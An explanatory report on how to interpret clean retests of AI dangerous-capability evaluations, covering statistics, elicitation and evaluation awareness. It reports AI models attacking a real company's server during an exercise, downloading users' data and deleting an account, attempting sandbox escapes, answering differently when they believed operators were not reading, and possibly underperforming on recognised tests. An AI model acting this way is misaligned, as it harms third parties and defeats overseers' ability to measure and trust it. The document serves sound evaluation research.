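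Inspectors found companies that repeated a test until they got a pass and then ignored the failures without scientific justification. The FDA calls this "testing into compliance". To prevent it, a laboratory should set the maximum number of retests in a written procedure before it has any results, and should not change that number in response to the results. The procedure should also define when testing ends. If the results are still unsatisfactory then, the company must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation.

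Under an open-ended rule, evaluators can rerun the test until they get a clean result and report only that one. Suppose, as in the earlier practice-server example, that a sound test flags a capable model 70% of the time. The evaluators then have a 30% chance of clearing a capable model on the first attempt and, if the attempts are independent, a 66% chance within three attempts and an 83% chance within five.

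Now suppose they decide beforehand to run the test five times and treat any flag as a warning. A capable model would avoid every flag only about once in 400 times. But this stricter rule would also flag a model that lacks the capability about 10% of the time, if each run had a 2% chance of a false flag. Evaluators can choose a different balance between these errors, but they need to do so before they see the results.

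The FDA also warns against combining a failed result with later passes. Results of 89%, 90% and 91% average 90%, which is just inside the limit, but the two retests tend to confirm that the batch is weak. Results of 80%, 85% and 105% have the same average but mainly show that the measurements are unreliable. The laboratory should therefore report every individual result. An AI evaluator who reports a success rate averaged over the faulty test and the retest would likewise hide whether the two results were close or far apart.

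Another FDA rule addresses the selective auditing described earlier. Some laboratories periodically run a reference solution through an instrument. If the readings show that the instrument has malfunctioned, the laboratory should set aside all the data from the suspect period, passes as well as failures. An AI developer that withdraws an alarming result because the grader was broken should likewise withdraw the reassuring results from the same grader.

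### How the cases compare

The cases differ on four points that an evaluator can check before accepting a fault as the explanation:

| | OPERA | Therac-25 after Hamilton | FDA guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did investigators reproduce the fault? | Yes, by screwing the connectors in wrongly | No, they could not reproduce the malfunction | Laboratories should test suspected errors on the retained material |
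| Did its size match the anomaly? | Yes, once they had also corrected the clock | Nobody could tell, because the cause was only a guess | The error must reasonably account for the result |
| Was the check independent? | Largely, through muons and ICARUS, which shared the GPS link | No, AECL judged its own repair | Partly, since a second chemist often does the retest, but within the same company |
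| Were the retest rules set beforehand? | Partly, since Strassler published what the outcomes would mean | AECL did not have to reproduce the overdose first | Yes, including the maximum number of retests |

Reproducing the fault comes first because the next check depends on it. The OPERA team could compare 73 ns with 58 ns only because it could measure the delay with the fibre both loose and tight. AECL had nothing comparable to measure. Independence matters most when the investigators would benefit from a particular answer, as AECL did and as a drug company or an AI developer usually does.

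Anthropic's July explanation resembled AECL's because Anthropic blamed a real fault before testing whether it explained what had happened. The September resampling experiments were closer to OPERA's work on the fibre, although Anthropic ran them itself.

Matching the size of a fault's effect to the size of the anomaly is also harder for an AI model. OPERA's physicists measured their anomaly in nanoseconds, while a break-in either happens or doesn't. Evaluators can compare rates over many runs, as in the earlier example of the leaky grader, but a single flagged run gives them much less to compare.

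### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Unlike a neutrino or a tablet, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Repairing the setup can even make the test easier to recognise, so the repair may change the model's behaviour as well as remove the fault. OPERA's physicists could treat a normal reading from sound equipment as a measurement of the neutrinos, but evaluators need further evidence before they treat a clean run as a measurement of what a model can do.

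When a drug laboratory retests, it uses part of the material that failed, and the FDA treats a test on newly collected material as a separate procedure. An AI developer, by contrast, may also change the model before the retest by retraining it, rewriting its standing instructions or adding a filter. If the new version passes, the developer learns something useful about the version it plans to release, but it can't tell whether the changes to the model or the corrected setup made the difference. To find out whether the fault caused the first result, evaluators need to keep the original version and run it on the corrected setup.

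The physicists also had the advantage of a strong reason to expect a fault. Many earlier searches for deviations from Einstein's theory had found nothing, and neutrinos from a star that exploded in 1987 had already set a much tighter limit on neutrino speed, though at lower energies. A new AI model has no comparable record, and its developers built it to be more capable than the last one, so perhaps they should expect surprising successes.

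## How much does a clean retest prove?

The evaluators have closed the route to the internet and run the model ten more times on the practice server, and it has never broken in. But a model that breaks in on one run in five still has an 11% chance of failing all ten times. The strength of the evidence from the retest depends on how likely it was to detect the ability in a model that has it.

### The highest success rate that fits a clean record

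Suppose the model succeeds on each run with the same probability, p, and that the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next. The model fails a single run with probability 1 − p, and fails all n runs with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the success rate, the less likely an unbroken string of failures becomes. To find the point where it becomes implausible, statisticians usually set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

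- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The result is the 95% upper confidence bound. Any model with a higher success rate would have less than a 5% chance of failing all n runs.

Statisticians often replace the exact formula with the rule of three, which puts the bound at 3/n. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for a small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the first equation reduces to np = 3. The shortcut is poor for ten runs but good for 50 or more:

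| Runs, all without a success | Exact bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a note on early medical trials, points out that the exact formula also works at confidence levels other than 95%. At 99% confidence, 50 clean runs give a bound of 8.8%, compared with 5.8% at 95%.

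The 95% means that evaluators who always calculate the bound this way will set it below the true success rate at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this particular model succeeds less than 5.8% of the time. *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, part of a long dispute among statisticians, quotes a textbook that separates the two because people may have other information about the case. A flagged test is such information, since evaluators who have already seen the model break into a company's server have reason to expect a higher success rate than they would from the clean runs alone. If every success rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally plausible beforehand, the two readings nearly agree, and Bayes' rule gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 5.7%.

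The formula also assumes that the evaluators chose the number of runs in advance. The bound no longer holds if they keep running new batches until they get a clean one, as some drug companies did with their samples. For tests whose length depends on the results, *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) points to confidence sequences, bounds that stay valid no matter when the evaluators stop. The evaluators must still count every run, including those in batches with failures.

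### What 50 clean runs can miss

The same formula gives the chance that a model with a known success rate passes the retest:

| True success rate | Passes 10 runs | Passes 50 runs | Passes 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 8% | Almost never |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 74% |

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. A retest of 50 runs has 64% power to detect a success rate of 2%, because a model with that rate would still fail all 50 runs 36% of the time. The power to detect a rate of 0.1% is only 5%, so a clean result would be almost certain whether or not the model had the ability.

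Low success rates matter because an attacker may be able to try many times. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 independent attempts, since the chance that they all fail is about one in 23,000. A developer who has seen only 50 clean runs can't confidently rule out a 1% success rate. The danger is smaller where each failure hurts the attacker, for example by alerting the defenders, or where the attacker can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

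### From 0.20 to what?

The evaluators who found that their grader passed every run were back at their original 0.20 probability that the model could break into a server of that difficulty. They can update it with the same rule as before, using the missing flag as the new evidence.

Suppose the retest as a whole has a sensitivity of 0.70, so it misses a capable model with probability 0.30. (If "capable" means succeeding on 2% of runs, this takes about 60 runs.) It also has the earlier 0.02 chance of flagging an incapable model, so an incapable model passes with probability 0.98. The retest comes out clean:

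- Prior odds: 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25
- Likelihood ratio: 0.30 / 0.98 = 0.31
- Posterior odds: 0.31 × 0.25 = 0.077
- Posterior probability: 0.077 / 1.077 = 0.07

With a sensitivity of 0.30, the likelihood ratio is 0.70 / 0.98, or 0.71, and the probability falls only to 0.15. The clean record would be the same in both cases, so the evaluators can't tell from it which figure to believe.

The result also depends on what was left of the original flag. A grader that passed 30% of failed runs left the probability at 0.39, and an access error, where the model really did break into a server of similar difficulty, left it near 0.90:

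| Clean retests | Starting from 0.20 | Starting from 0.39 | Starting from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, sensitivity 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| One, sensitivity 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| Five, sensitivity 0.30 each, independent misses | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Five, sensitivity 0.30 each, one shared blind spot | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.86 |

One clean retest at a sensitivity of 0.70 should reassure a developer more after some of these errors than after others. If the grader was completely broken, the retest leaves about a one in fourteen chance that the model has the capability. After an access error, the model probably still has the capability, and three independent clean retests of that quality would be needed to bring the probability back to 0.20.

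### When five retests count as one

The last two rows of the table show the same five results under different assumptions. If the misses are independent, each clean retest multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 0.71, and five multiply them by 0.19. If every retest would miss the capability for the same reason, the first result determines the other four, so they add no evidence.

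Retests can all miss the same capability, most obviously when they share a masking error such as the five-minute time limit in the earlier example. A model that needs an hour will fail every retest run under that limit.

Real retests will often fall between these extremes. Suppose the test can never detect the ability in half of the models that have it. Clean results can then rule out only the other half. However many times the evaluators rerun the test, they can't reduce the odds below half of 0.25, a probability of 0.11, without using a different test.

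Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, borrows a correction for related results from survey research. If evaluators run m tests in each group of similar tests, they divide the total number of runs by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ measures how strongly results within a group go together, from 0 for independent results to 1 for identical ones. With 25 runs in a group and a ρ of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. Three hundred runs then count as about 88, and the upper bound rises from 1.0% to roughly 3.3%. If all 300 runs belong to one group and ρ is 1, they count as a single run. The correction is an approximation, and Kaur recommends modelling the dependence directly where it is large.

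Evaluators also have to decide what counts as one run. If an expert tries to break a model's defences with a hundred messages, each building on the last reply, Kaur counts that as one attempt. A second independent attempt has to start from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse these formulas in their own favour by counting each message separately.

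Readers of a safety report for Anthropic's Claude 2 could confuse the number of harmful responses with the number of prompts that produced one. Kaur notes that the company sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and found a harmful response to four of the prompts. Readers can calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate among all 1,640 responses, which is closer to what users would experience.

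### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

If a test flags capable models more often than incapable ones, a clean retest must lower the probability that the model is capable, because a capable model is less likely than an incapable one to produce a clean result. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which Feres and Feres (2023) attribute to Carl Sagan in their paper of the same name, is therefore wrong about such a test if taken literally.

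The more sensitive the test, the more a clean retest lowers the probability that the model has the dangerous capability. If the retest would catch 99% of capable models, one clean result lowers that probability from 0.20 to about 0.003. If it flags capable and incapable models equally often, the probability stays at 0.20, and a clean result is not evidence that the capability is absent.

People reason this way without doing the arithmetic. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* describes a shopper looking for a durian, a fruit with a very strong smell. The shopper smells nothing and suspects that the shop has none, then sniffs a mandarin to check that their nose is working. If they can smell it, they can be confident that there are no durians nearby. The mandarin is a positive control, something the detector should find if it is working. It is only a rough one, because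 a nose that can smell a mandarin up close might still miss a durian across the shop.

Scientists sometimes make the stronger claim too. Some researchers had linked a virus called XMRV to chronic fatigue syndrome. In the dispute that followed, one team tested blinded samples, found no infection, and reported an "absence of evidence" in the title of its paper. *A cautionary tale of virus and disease*, a commentary by a retrovirus specialist, called that title too modest and argued that the team had found firm evidence of absence.

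The slogan is a fair warning about a negative result when nobody knows how sensitive the test was. *Interpreting Null Findings from Trials of Alcohol Brief Interventions* discusses trials that found no significant difference between patients who received a short intervention and those who didn't. From the conventional significance test alone, researchers can't tell whether the intervention had no effect or the trial was unable to detect one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask, when a trial reports no side effects, how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

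AI developers often leave out the equivalent details. In a preliminary review of nine published safety documents, Kaur found only one harm measurement with exact counts of both harmful results and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly the trials were related.

### A formal test for absence

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, treats the claim that a model lacks a capability as a one-sided hypothesis test. Evaluators first choose a threshold, the success rate at which they would consider the capability dangerous. They then assume that the model's rate is at least that high, and reject this assumption only if it makes the observed results sufficiently unlikely.

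When no run succeeds, this test is equivalent to the confidence bound. At the 5% level, evaluators need 149 clean runs to conclude that the success rate is below 2%, and 299 to conclude that it is below 1%. The test usefully puts the burden of proof on the claim that the capability is absent, and it makes evaluators name a threshold before they make that claim. If they want to claim a rate below 1% but can do only 50 runs, they know in advance that no result will support the claim.

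Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations that reported a missing capability were underpowered for the policy claims that accompanied them. They inferred their thresholds from those claims, so someone who read the claims differently might reach another verdict from the same data. An underpowered evaluation may still be right about its model, but its data don't support that conclusion well enough.

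They also propose a sequential test, in which evaluators check after every run whether they can stop. It provides the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the model lacks the capability. It is based on a test by the statistician Abraham Wald, and *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the rule for trials that either succeed or fail.

Suppose the evaluators want to distinguish a success rate of 2% from an acceptable one of 0.1%. After each run, they update the ratio of the probability of the results so far under the 0.1% rate to their probability under the 2% rate. Each clean run multiplies the ratio by 0.999 / 0.98, or about 1.02. Each success multiplies it by 0.001 / 0.02, or 0.05, which takes another 156 clean runs to offset. To keep both kinds of error to about 5%, the evaluators clear the model when the ratio reaches 19 and flag it when the ratio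 falls to 1/19. If the model never succeeds, the ratio reaches 19 after 154 runs.

With a clean record, the sequential test saves runs compared with some fixed plans but not others. It needs about a third fewer than a fixed plan that allows one success, which takes 236 runs to keep both errors below 5%. A fixed plan that allows no successes needs only 149. No stopping rule can rule out a 2% success rate in fewer runs at the same error limit, because a model with that rate has more than a 5% chance of getting through any shorter series without a success. However, the 149-run plan wrongly flags a model with the acceptable 0.1% rate about 14% of the time.

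The number of clean runs needed also depends on the acceptable rate. If the evaluators had chosen 1% instead of 0.1%, they would have needed 291 clean runs instead of 154. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), which discusses the use of Wald's test for driver-assistance systems, criticises one way of deriving the acceptable rate as arbitrary, even though the rate has a large effect on the amount of testing.

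Most developers test for more than one dangerous capability, which gives them more chances to be wrong. Suppose a model has ten such capabilities, each exactly at its threshold, and every test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing the model. If the tests are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will wrongly clear it. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the ten tests, so each gets 0.5%, and the number of clean runs needed to exclude a 2% success rate rises from 149 to 263. The Simes correction can be less demanding when several results are strong, but it isn't valid for every kind of dependence between tests.

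Whether a developer needs to correct for multiple tests depends on the decision. If the developer will release the model only if it passes all ten tests, no correction is needed. Even if the model has just one of the capabilities, the test for that capability already limits the chance of a wrongful release to 5%. But a developer who publishes ten separate findings of absence and wants all ten to be right does need a correction.

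### How far can a clean result move belief?

Kaur starts from beliefs instead of error rates and calculates the number of clean trials that would reduce the odds of a worrying harm rate by a given factor. The alternative in these calculations is a rate half as high, because safety reports often claim an improvement of about that size:

| Worrying harm rate | Trials to halve the odds | Trials to divide the odds by 10 | Trials to divide the odds by 100 |
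|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight evaluation suites Kaur examined has 2,100 items. Such suites can provide strong evidence about harms that occur in about 1% of trials, but very little about harms a hundred times rarer. Kaur argues that, for the rarest harms, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of enlarging their benchmarks.

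These figures depend on which alternative harm rate the evaluator chooses. Harm rates of 1% and 0.5% both produce fairly clean records, so it takes many trials to tell them apart. An evaluator asking whether a model has an ability at all might compare 1% with zero. In that comparison, 230 clean trials divide the odds by ten, about half as many as in the table. With any alternative, the number of trials needed still rises steeply for rarer harms. Kaur also had to assume the harm rates, since developers have published few estimates for leading models.

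Kaur finds that a clean record can be stronger evidence than a record with a single failure. With 520 trials and a worrying rate of 1%, a clean record provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a record with one harmful result. Both records are evidence for the lower rate in this example, because a model with a 1% rate would produce about five harmful results. The comparison is useful for estimating how often a model does something harmful, but it doesn't apply to a dangerous capability that a single genuine success would establish.

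Kaur separately claims that a null result, however many trials it includes, is almost worthless for showing that no elicitation method could make a model produce a harmful output. That is too strong as a general claim. If a model with the capability would succeed on even 1% of trials, 1,000 clean trials make the capability very unlikely. The claim holds if the test's method would almost never elicit the capability, because more trials with that method add very little.

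Evaluators can therefore gain more from a better test than from a longer one. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a skilled attempt to break a model succeeds 90% of the time if the model is unsafe and 10% of the time if it is acceptable. If one such attempt fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts that elicits harm in 0.1% of trials on an unsafe model and 0.05% on an acceptable one, evaluators would need about 4,400 clean trials to lower the odds as much.

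For a failed attempt to be strong evidence, the attempt also usually has to fail against acceptable models. If it succeeds against 85% of them instead of 10%, one failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by only 1.5. Developers who report only how often their attempts succeed against unsafe models therefore leave out half of what readers need. Measuring that rate requires a model known to have the capability, and Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the results.

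### From one task to the capability

Even if the evaluators run the practice server 300 times and every run is independent, the 1.0% bound applies only to that server, harness, prompt and time limit. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides a capability evaluation into four steps. Evaluators choose a measure of risk, build a proxy task, elicit the model's best performance on it, and extrapolate to the setting they care about. The confidence bound accounts for chance variation in the third step, but it doesn't cover poor elicitation or the extrapolation.

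Test results give only a lower bound on what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) adds that a score supports statistical predictions about other tasks from the same set, but not about real-world tasks, which don't come from a test set.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, mathematically model test results as a lower bound on a system's danger. They rank tests by the severity of the danger each can detect, and estimate a system's danger from the most severe test it passes. The estimate will be too low if the tests near the system's true level are missing or insensitive, but it can never be too high, because they assume that a system always fails tests above its true level. A crediting error breaks that assumption. Repairing the grader removes the false successes, but the method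 still tends to underestimate danger.

The choice of tasks can matter more than the number of runs. Suppose a capable model always breaks into 30% of servers of a certain difficulty and never into the others. If the evaluators run it 300 times on one randomly chosen server, it has a 70% chance of a clean record. If they choose ten servers at random and run it 30 times on each, it has only a 3% chance. Evaluators who treated the runs as independent would report the same 1.0% bound after a clean record under either plan, because both use 300 runs.

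Ten test servers may not represent what attackers would find. Kaur points out that a clean result on one set of prompts puts no limit on the harm rate for another set without some assumption connecting the two. Kaur also compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries, and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But those queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with, and considers building one a higher priority than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

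## Why can a capable model pass the retest, and how can the retest guard against it?

The calculations for a clean retest depend on how likely the test was to catch a capable model, and evaluators can greatly overestimate that probability. The corrected setup may never give the model a chance to act, or the evaluators may not try hard enough to bring out its ability. The model may refuse the task or behave differently because it recognises a test, and sometimes the test could not have recorded a success at all. Repeating the same retest does not fix any of these problems.

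### The repair takes away the opportunity

In the Claude Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model attacked its assigned target for about 1,800 actions without finding the secret string. It then came across the real company with the similar name. Within about 100 more actions, it downloaded the email addresses of all the company's users, read their data and deleted an account.

If the evaluators had closed the internet connection and the model had otherwise done the same things, the record would show one long failure against the assigned target. The repair would have removed only the easier target, so the model would be just as able to enter a poorly defended company's system as before, even though the result would look clean.

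The sealed run shows whether the model can break into the assigned target, but not whether it would attack a stranger's system when it gets stuck, because the model can't reach one during the run.

To test that, evaluators need to recreate the opportunity inside containment. For the practice server, engineers could build an imitation company server about as hard to enter as the real one, and an imitation of the open route that leads only to that server. They would then run the same version of the model with the route open and with it closed, using the same prompt and time limit. If the model attacks the imitation server in 20 of 50 runs with the route open, the evaluators know it still attacks when it can. If it never attacks, they have some reassurance, but the imitation may lack whatever set off the original attack.

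One simulated test isn't enough, as Anthropic's results show. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did about equally badly in a simulated capture-the-flag exercise. Anthropic also gave the models ordinary programming and data tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Opus 5 tried to break out in 15% of those runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. An evaluator who had run only the sandbox tasks would have thought Mythos 5.1 far safer than the capture-the-flag exercise suggests.

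A model can also fail to show a capability because it gets stuck at an earlier stage of the test. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack focused on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. The model failed because it got stuck on the IT sections, so AISI warned that the result doesn't necessarily show that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems. Evaluators can address this by starting some runs past the point where the model got stuck.

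### How hard did the evaluators try?

The elicitation gap is the difference between how well a model performs in a test and how well it could perform with better elicitation. This gap can be large. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better prompts, tools and similar techniques improved performance as much as training the model with five to twenty times more computation.

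Much of the recent evidence concerns how long evaluators let a model work. They usually limit this in tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
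|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large averages combine very different results across models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The gains on the programming benchmarks were small partly because the budgets were already generous. McFadyen and colleagues add that a small gain is specific to their protocol, since other tools or another way of using the tokens might have helped more.

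Hacking tasks are among those where the token budget matters most. McFadyen and colleagues also examined ten models on 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, and all ten were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, on work with Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

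A small token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how long a hacking task can be, in human working time, for a model to still complete it 80% of the time. For one recent model, that length was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with 50 million. If an expert would need three hours to hack the practice server, a model that usually succeeds with the larger budget could easily fail every attempt in a retest with the smaller one.

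Many short runs don't make up for this. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the tokens worked best on questions the model could answer without tools, and worst on tasks where it works step by step in an environment that keeps its changes. Breaking into a server is the second kind of task. Evaluators who shorten each run to fit in more runs may get a tighter confidence bound on a much less useful success rate.

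A model can also gain more from repeated attempts when it learns that an answer was wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing repeated answers raised scores by 25.2 points with this feedback and by 9.3 points without it. An attacker usually gets this feedback by seeing whether a break-in worked. A retest that accepts one answer and ends the run gives the model less help than an attacker would have.

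More computation doesn't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that reached its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. A substantially larger token budget brought almost no further successes. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets improved Cybench scores, but far from uniformly, and brought no meaningful improvement on a set of defensive tasks. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a run that ran out of tokens would have succeeded with more.

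*Beyond Success Rate* considers comparisons most credible when they use the same completed run to determine what the result would have been under a lower limit. To do this, an evaluator only needs to run the model once with a large budget and note when each success came.

The method is harder to apply when the model never succeeds in the retest, because its success rate is then zero at every budget, whether or not it has reached its limit. Evaluators can instead score partial progress. AISI divides The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, into 32 steps. No model that AISI tested finished the exercise with fewer than 30 million tokens. A model that completes more steps with every increase in budget hasn't reached its limit, even if it never finishes.

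### Tools, training and the determined user

Attackers can also change the software around a model or train the model further. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker could gain from eight hours of computing on an H100, a chip widely used for AI. The attacker had no outside help but could let the model try more often or for longer, revise the prompt and workflow, or train the model on its own successful attempts. Within that budget, an open model's score on a set of high-school hacking exercises rose by more than 40% relative to its starting score.

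The exercises were easy and the model was modest by 2026 standards, so the figure is weak evidence about hard targets. Wei and colleagues also point out that some targets limit repeated attempts. A login page may lock an account after several failures, while an attacker can make unlimited attempts on a file on their own computer. A retest should give the model as many fresh starts as the real target would allow.

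OpenAI made a much larger effort before it released the weights of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of more than a million dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model still fell short of OpenAI's o3 overall, and OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk in both fields.

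Evaluators can match their effort to a stated attacker in the same way. An amateur using a chat window can write better prompts and try again. A criminal group may build its own software around the model. If the weights are public, attackers can retrain the model, so the retest should include retraining. Even if the weights are private, evaluators can retrain the model to gain an advantage over attackers, but they lose that advantage if someone steals the weights.

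Small shortfalls in a test's configuration can combine into a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with nine parts of the configuration, such as tools and reasoning settings. If each part brings out 95% of what it could and their effects multiply, the test shows only 63% of the model's performance. At 90% each, it shows 39%. Real settings can compensate for one another, so the calculation is only a rough guide. Even so, evaluators who defend each setting as nearly good enough could greatly underestimate the model.

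Cost is a weak reason for a small budget when only one flag is in question. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and at most $60. Ruling out a 2% success rate takes 149 runs without a success, which would cost about $1,500 at that average. Repeating this for every dangerous capability and every model version would cost far more, but one flag seldom requires that.

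### When a refusal looks like inability

The released version of gpt-oss scored 0.0 on a set of free-response biology questions because it refused to answer them. Wallace and colleagues retrained the model so that it almost never refused, and also trained it in biology. The retrained model scored above the human experts used for comparison. The biology training explains part of the rise, so the experiment doesn't show exactly how much ability the refusals had hidden. But an evaluator who took the zero as a measure of the model's knowledge would have greatly underestimated it.

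Filters around a model can have the same effect. The Claude models in the 2026 intrusions ran without the filters that Anthropic puts around its products to stop hacking. Anthropic later ran the transcripts of the first three incidents through the filters of three of its products. All three products' filters triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, while processing the instructions for the exercise. If the evaluators had rerun the test on a finished product, the filter would have ended every run before the model attacked anything, so the clean record would have contained no information about the model's skill.

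Evaluators who want to measure skill therefore need a version of the model without trained refusals or filters. Wallace and colleagues made one by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests, and found that it could keep its general scientific ability. This is worth checking each time, because clumsy retraining can damage a model, which may then score low because of the damage rather than refusals. Evaluators can also test the same skill with a harmless task. Only one of the four biology tests that Wallace and colleagues ran themselves met substantial refusals.

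A model without safeguards is also more dangerous to test. The Claude incidents happened while such models were running in badly isolated environments. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside testing firms must meet before they run its unreleased models without the hacking safeguards. Before the first run of a retest that follows an access error, someone other than the person who fixed the network should confirm that it is closed.

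Evaluators should count a refused run as missing data about skill. If 40 of 50 runs end in refusal and the other ten in failure, evaluators have at most ten attempts to judge from, and the upper bound on the success rate is 26% instead of 6%. Even 26% may be too low, since the model may refuse most often on runs where it could have succeeded.

Tests of the finished product, with its filters in place, measure how well the safeguards work. A developer can rely on them when deciding about a release, but they don't support the claim that the underlying model lacks the capability.

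### A model that recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. A model that believes evaluators are watching may behave more cautiously than it would elsewhere, or more aggressively because it thinks nobody in a simulation can be harmed. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* warns that a misaligned model might deliberately underperform if it recognises a test for a dangerous capability.

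Anthropic's experiments on the Claude transcripts show signs of both effects. When Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 run and asked the model about possible harm, it acknowledged some in 13% of its answers. That figure rose to 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic does not consider the effect large, but the increase suggests that whether the model acknowledged harm depended partly on the apparent audience.

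The other effect could help explain why models in the simulated capture-the-flag exercise did severe harm only after describing something as fake. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded that something was fake less often than Mythos 5 did, and they were less likely to do severe harm when they reached that conclusion. So one model can have a lower harm rate than another because it is more easily fooled by the imitation, because it is more careful in situations it thinks are fake, or both.

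How much awareness evaluators find depends on how they define it. In its written reasoning, the early version of Opus 4.6 in the fourth incident never described its surroundings as simulated, so a search for that idea would give an awareness rate of 0%. Yet in 87% of that reasoning, the model treated the machines it was attacking as part of the exercise. The model was in an exercise, as it believed, but those machines were not part of it.

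Outside reviewers have doubted a clean assessment for this reason. In 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its developer's work. METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which it thought evaluation awareness might have reduced. It also pointed to minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it would have been less confident if people had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

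The repair itself can show the model that it is being tested, for example if the evaluators close the internet connection and replace live websites with a few crude copies. If the model then stops attacking, either change could be the reason.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by testing skill and conduct separately. In a skill test, they can tell the model that it is in an authorised exercise and ask it to succeed. The model then has less reason to hold back, and it doesn't matter much that it knows about the test. In a conduct test, the setting has to look real. Evaluators should vary the clues about whether it is real, as Anthropic did in its resampling, and report results separately for runs in which the model seemed to believe those clues.

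This separation depends on evaluators knowing what the model believed. They can read its reasoning or pause a run and ask, but a model doesn't always write down everything that affects its behaviour, and its answers change with the wording of the question. Anthropic's automated auditor also wrote the simulated people's messages, which may have revealed to the model that it was in a simulation. Nobody has yet shown that a model's behaviour in a simulated setting reliably predicts its behaviour in a real one.

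### Could the test have caught anything?

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of science who rejects the Bayesian answer to Duhem's problem, sets a demanding standard for evidence, which she calls the severity requirement. A result supports a claim only if it fits the claim and the test would very probably have given a less favourable result if the claim were false. A clean record always fits the claim that a capability is absent, so the difficulty lies in meeting the second condition.

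How severely a record of failures tests a claim depends on the success rate the claim rules out. Suppose a model fails in ten independent runs of a sound test. A model that succeeds half the time would have had a 99.9% chance of at least one success, so the ten runs are a severe test of the claim that the model's success rate is below 50%. But a model with a 1% success rate would have had only a 10% chance of at least one success, so the runs hardly test the claim that the rate is below 1%.

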